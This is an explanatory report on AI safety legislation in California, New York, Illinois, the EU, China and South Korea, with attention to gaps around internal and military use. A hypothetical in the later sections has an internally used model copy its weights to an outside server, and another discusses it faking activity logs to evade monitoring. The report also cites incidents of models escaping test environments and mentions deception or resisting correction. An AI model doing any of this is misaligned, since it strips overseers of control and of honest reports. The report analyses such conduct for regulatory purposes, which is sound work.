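Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that a federal law should go further than California's SB 53 by barring companies from releasing models that pose unreasonable catastrophic risks and by letting agencies set minimum safety measures. The advocacy group accepts that California can correct a weak law fairly easily, because its legislature passes hundreds of substantial bills a year, while Congress moves far more slowly.

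Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, describes SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later laws. Companies choose and disclose their own precautions, and public bodies check what they say. Ziosi still finds that California needs more capacity to evaluate models and must make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. This is a good case for SB 53 as a first step, though it depends on the later laws being passed.

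### California's next step

Newsom signed two laws on AI auditors on 9 September 2026. SB 813 sets criteria for designating independent verification organisations, which the California Assembly describes as "super-auditors" able to judge whether a model goes beyond the legal minimum. AB 1405 requires the state to set up a register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, only registered auditors may audit a company's compliance with the state's AI laws. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, objected that California was creating its own auditing regime while national and international standards were still developing. OpenAI, which had fought SB 1047, supported both laws.

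These laws regulate auditors but don't require frontier developers to hire any. In November, the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) recommended that the state change this by setting baseline standards for every AI company and requiring independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. Under the proposal, officials could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and could cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

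Much of this resembles SB 1047, the bill Newsom vetoed two years earlier, and some of it is stricter. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut down their models, while the new proposal would let the state order a shutdown. Newsom's office justified the change by citing dozens of recent incidents in which models had escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses in outside platforms. That reasoning is consistent with his earlier request for empirical evidence. But the recommendations are not law, and Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so any resulting bill would need his successor's signature.

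### New York and Illinois

New York similarly weakened its RAISE Act. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 forbade large developers to release a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that legislators change it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her objection that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity".

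The amended act, which she signed on 27 March 2026, follows California's closely and no longer contains the ban. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that it also covers fewer large developers, because it now identifies them by revenue. The maximum fines fell from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation, and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones.

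New York's law is stronger than California's because it requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours and lets the state's financial regulator write and enforce detailed rules without a new statute.

Illinois followed on 6 July 2026 with the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. The act requires yearly audits, which California does not, and it also requires large AI companies to have risk frameworks, according to ABC7 Chicago's *Governor JB Pritzker signs AI bill into law* (2026). Pritzker said Congress and the president should pass something similar, as quoted in Dougherty's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026).

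### China and South Korea

China regulated AI products before Europe did, one type at a time. Rules on recommendation algorithms took effect in March 2022 and let users switch off personalised recommendations. Rules on deepfakes followed in January 2023, and the Interim Measures on generative AI in August 2023. The Interim Measures require a security assessment only for chatbots that could influence public opinion, and the providers of those chatbots must also file details of their algorithms. The national internet regulator had registered 346 generative AI services by the end of March 2025.

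A technical document from February 2024 describes the assessment. The provider prepares at least 2,000 test questions, including at least 500 that the model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95% of those. It must also answer nearly all of a second set of questions that are sensitive but legitimate, so a provider cannot pass with a chatbot that refuses everything. Political content comes first among the risks, which also include discrimination and copyright infringement.

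This rule applies before a product reaches the market, and an official can block the product's release. A similar procedure could test whether a model deceives its developers or resists correction, but a misaligned model could pass the current one.

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. It requires companies to label AI-generated content and to take extra care with "high-impact" uses such as medical care and hiring. Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations must assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life, watch for safety incidents and report the results to the science ministry. These duties are close to the European ones, but the maximum fine is 30 million won (about $20,000), a negligible sum for a frontier developer. The government also promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. The ministry can order a company to stop or correct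 a violation, which is probably more useful than the power to fine.

### Promised laws and an unfinished treaty

In July 2024 Britain's new government promised to place requirements on developers of the most powerful AI models, but it had not introduced a bill by the end of 2025. Canada's government did introduce a bill, the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, in June 2022. The bill left the definition of a "high-impact" system to later regulations, so it was hard to tell whom it would bind. It lapsed when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025, and the next government did not revive it. China's cabinet put a general AI law on its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024, then left it off the plan for 2025.

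The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, opened the first binding international treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. The United States, Britain and the EU signed immediately, but signing does not bind them. The treaty takes effect only after five ratifications, including at least three by Council of Europe members, and it had not reached that number by the end of 2025.

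Even in force, the treaty would impose few direct requirements on developers. It obliges governments to ensure that AI is consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but lets each government choose how to apply this to private companies. It sets no fines. Its main value may be to commit countries without an AI law to assessing AI's risks in some form.

The table compares the main laws that have been passed and have a fixed starting date.

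| Law | Who has duties | Main duties | Applies from | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, banned practices | Anyone who sells or uses the system | Not to do so | February 2025, with further bans from December 2026 | €35 million or 7% of turnover |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Makers and professional users | Risk management, records, human oversight | December 2027 or August 2028 | €15 million or 3% of turnover |
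| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | Providers of the models | Testing, risk reduction, incident reports, security | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| California SB 53 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, mainly those with over $500 million in revenue | Published framework, risk summaries, incident reports | January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
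| New York RAISE Act | Much the same developers | Similar, with incident reports in 72 hours | January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million |
| China, Interim Measures on generative AI | Providers of services to the public in mainland China | Security assessment, algorithm filing, control of content | August 2023 | Suspension of the service, plus penalties under older laws |
| South Korea AI Basic Act | AI companies, with extra duties above 10²⁶ operations | Labelling, risk assessment, incident monitoring | January 2026 | 30 million won |

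### Why do counts of AI laws say so little?

AI looks heavily regulated if you count the laws. American states passed one AI-related law in 2016, 49 in 2023 and 131 in 2024, according to Stanford University's annual AI Index. The National Conference of State Legislatures found that 38 states adopted about 100 AI measures in 2025.

Every measure counts equally in these totals. The Conference's examples from 2025 include an Arkansas law on who owns content made with AI, a North Dakota law against using an AI-powered robot to stalk people, and Montana's "right to compute" law, which mainly limits the government's power to restrict computing. A law that makes regulation harder therefore counts as much as SB 53. A law like Japan's 2025 AI law, which has no penalty for companies that ignore its request to cooperate with government policy, would count just as much.

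Counts of AI laws can also miss laws that matter. American states passed several laws on self-driving cars in 2016, yet the AI Index found only one AI-related law for that year. The totals also leave out the negligence and discrimination laws that courts apply to AI. The EU's AI Act counts as one law, even though it has more than 100 articles and binds 27 countries.

Only a few laws cover loss of control over AI. In the EU, the duties on systemic risk cover it through the code of practice. California's and New York's definitions of catastrophic risk also cover it, and South Korea's duties for the largest models are broad enough to include it. None of these laws sets a level of danger at which every developer must stop.

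### A model that nobody outside can use

Suppose an American company with $2 billion in yearly revenue trains a model using 3 × 10²⁶ operations at a data centre in California. The company doesn't sell the model. Its engineers use the model to write software and run experiments on the next one, so the model has access to the company's code and many of its chips. One weekend the model gets onto the internet and copies its weights to a rented server. Nobody is hurt, and engineers delete the copy on Monday.

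Internal use of this kind matters because a company often gives its newest model to its own staff first. The model may have more freedom there than any customer would allow, and fewer people monitor it. If it helps design its successor, a flaw in its goals could carry over to the next model.

In the **EU**, the company probably has no duties. The AI Act applies to models that a provider places on the European market, and it exempts research, testing and development before that point. The Act is less clear about a European company that uses an unreleased model in its daily business. Under its *Recital 97*, the duties on models should not apply to purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service and do not affect people's rights, but models with systemic risk should "always be subject" to the relevant duties. However, a recital explains a law and does not create duties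 of its own. This one also excludes models used only for research, development and prototyping before release, so a company that used its model only for experiments would have the better argument for exemption.

Once the company has released the model in Europe, the Act requires it to assess risks from the model's development as well as its use. Companies that signed the code of practice also agreed to report a serious security breach within five days, including cases where a model copies its own weights outside the company.

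**California** has the clearest rules on how AI companies use their own models internally. A company's published framework must explain how it manages catastrophic risk from this use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. The company must review its precautions before using a model extensively, and send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its risk assessments every three months or on another reasonable schedule it sets. It does not have to publish a report on a model until it releases the model.

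Yet the company may not have to report the escape. Three of SB 53's four definitions of a critical safety incident require actual harm, such as a loss of control that causes death or injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The company would probably have to report the escape within 15 days if the model had faked its activity logs, but would not have to if the model had simply used an unprotected connection, because that involves no deception. SB 1047 would have covered both cases, because it counted an escape of weights as an incident if it increased the risk of critical harm.

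Even after a report, the Office of Emergency Services could not order the company to stop using the model. The report would be exempt from the state's public records law, and the public would see only anonymous totals, due yearly from January 2027. SB 53 forbids the company to retaliate against an employee responsible for such risks who warns the attorney general. A company with less than $500 million in revenue would not need a framework or have to send the summaries.

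In **New York**, the company has no duties under the RAISE Act until January 2027. From then, the act applies to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating" in the state, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. A model that runs only in California and serves only Californian staff seems to fall outside it. If engineers in a Manhattan office use the model, the company would struggle to argue that it does not operate in New York, and duties much like California's would follow.

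In **China**, the rules on chatbots would not cover a company in the same position, because the Interim Measures expressly exclude organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. Ordinary law on data and network security would still apply. Rules on ethics review in science and technology, in force since December 2023, also require outside experts to re-examine certain projects, including highly autonomous decision systems for situations that endanger safety or health. A laboratory's coding model does not obviously fit that description, though officials could decide that it does.

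There are two arguments for leaving AI companies' internal work unregulated, though neither explains why a company should be free to keep a model's actual escape secret. First, researchers have to provoke dangerous behaviour to study it, and a law that treated every bad result as an incident would discourage them from looking. Second, a regulator that collects details of unreleased models becomes a target for spies. California's law partly addresses these concerns by exempting deception that a test was designed to provoke and by limiting which officials may read the reports.

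### Military and security use

Laws on AI generally do not cover national security. The AI Act does not apply to systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, even if a private company runs them. South Korea's law exempts systems used only for defence or security. The Council of Europe's treaty excludes national defence and lets countries exempt activities that protect their security interests.

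California cannot regulate the armed forces, because the federal government controls them. SB 53 excludes lawful federal activity from its definition of catastrophic risk, and it does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal body. A company could therefore have fewer duties for the model it supplies to the Pentagon than for the version it sells to the public.

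Governments have serious reasons for these exemptions. Publishing how a military model fails would help an enemy defeat it, and a civilian inspector may lack the clearance and experience to judge a weapon. EU countries also never gave the EU authority over their national security, so the AI Act had little basis for covering it. Armed forces also already have their own rules. The law of war applies to an attack regardless of the technology used, and since 2012 the US Defense Department has required senior officials to review many autonomous weapons before development.

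However, those rules mainly concern whom a weapon attacks and who is responsible for its use. They are not designed to detect misalignment in general-purpose models. A misaligned model in a ministry would be at least as dangerous as the same model in a bank, since it might have access to weapons, intelligence systems and networks built to survive an attack.

The AI Act exempts AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. If a company sells one system to both hospitals and armies, the Act still covers the civilian use. The exemption refers only to AI systems, so a company that puts a general-purpose model on the European market keeps its duties even if an army is among its customers. A laboratory that built a frontier model only for its own government would have no such duties, and the model's safety would depend on whatever tests that government chose to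 run in secret.
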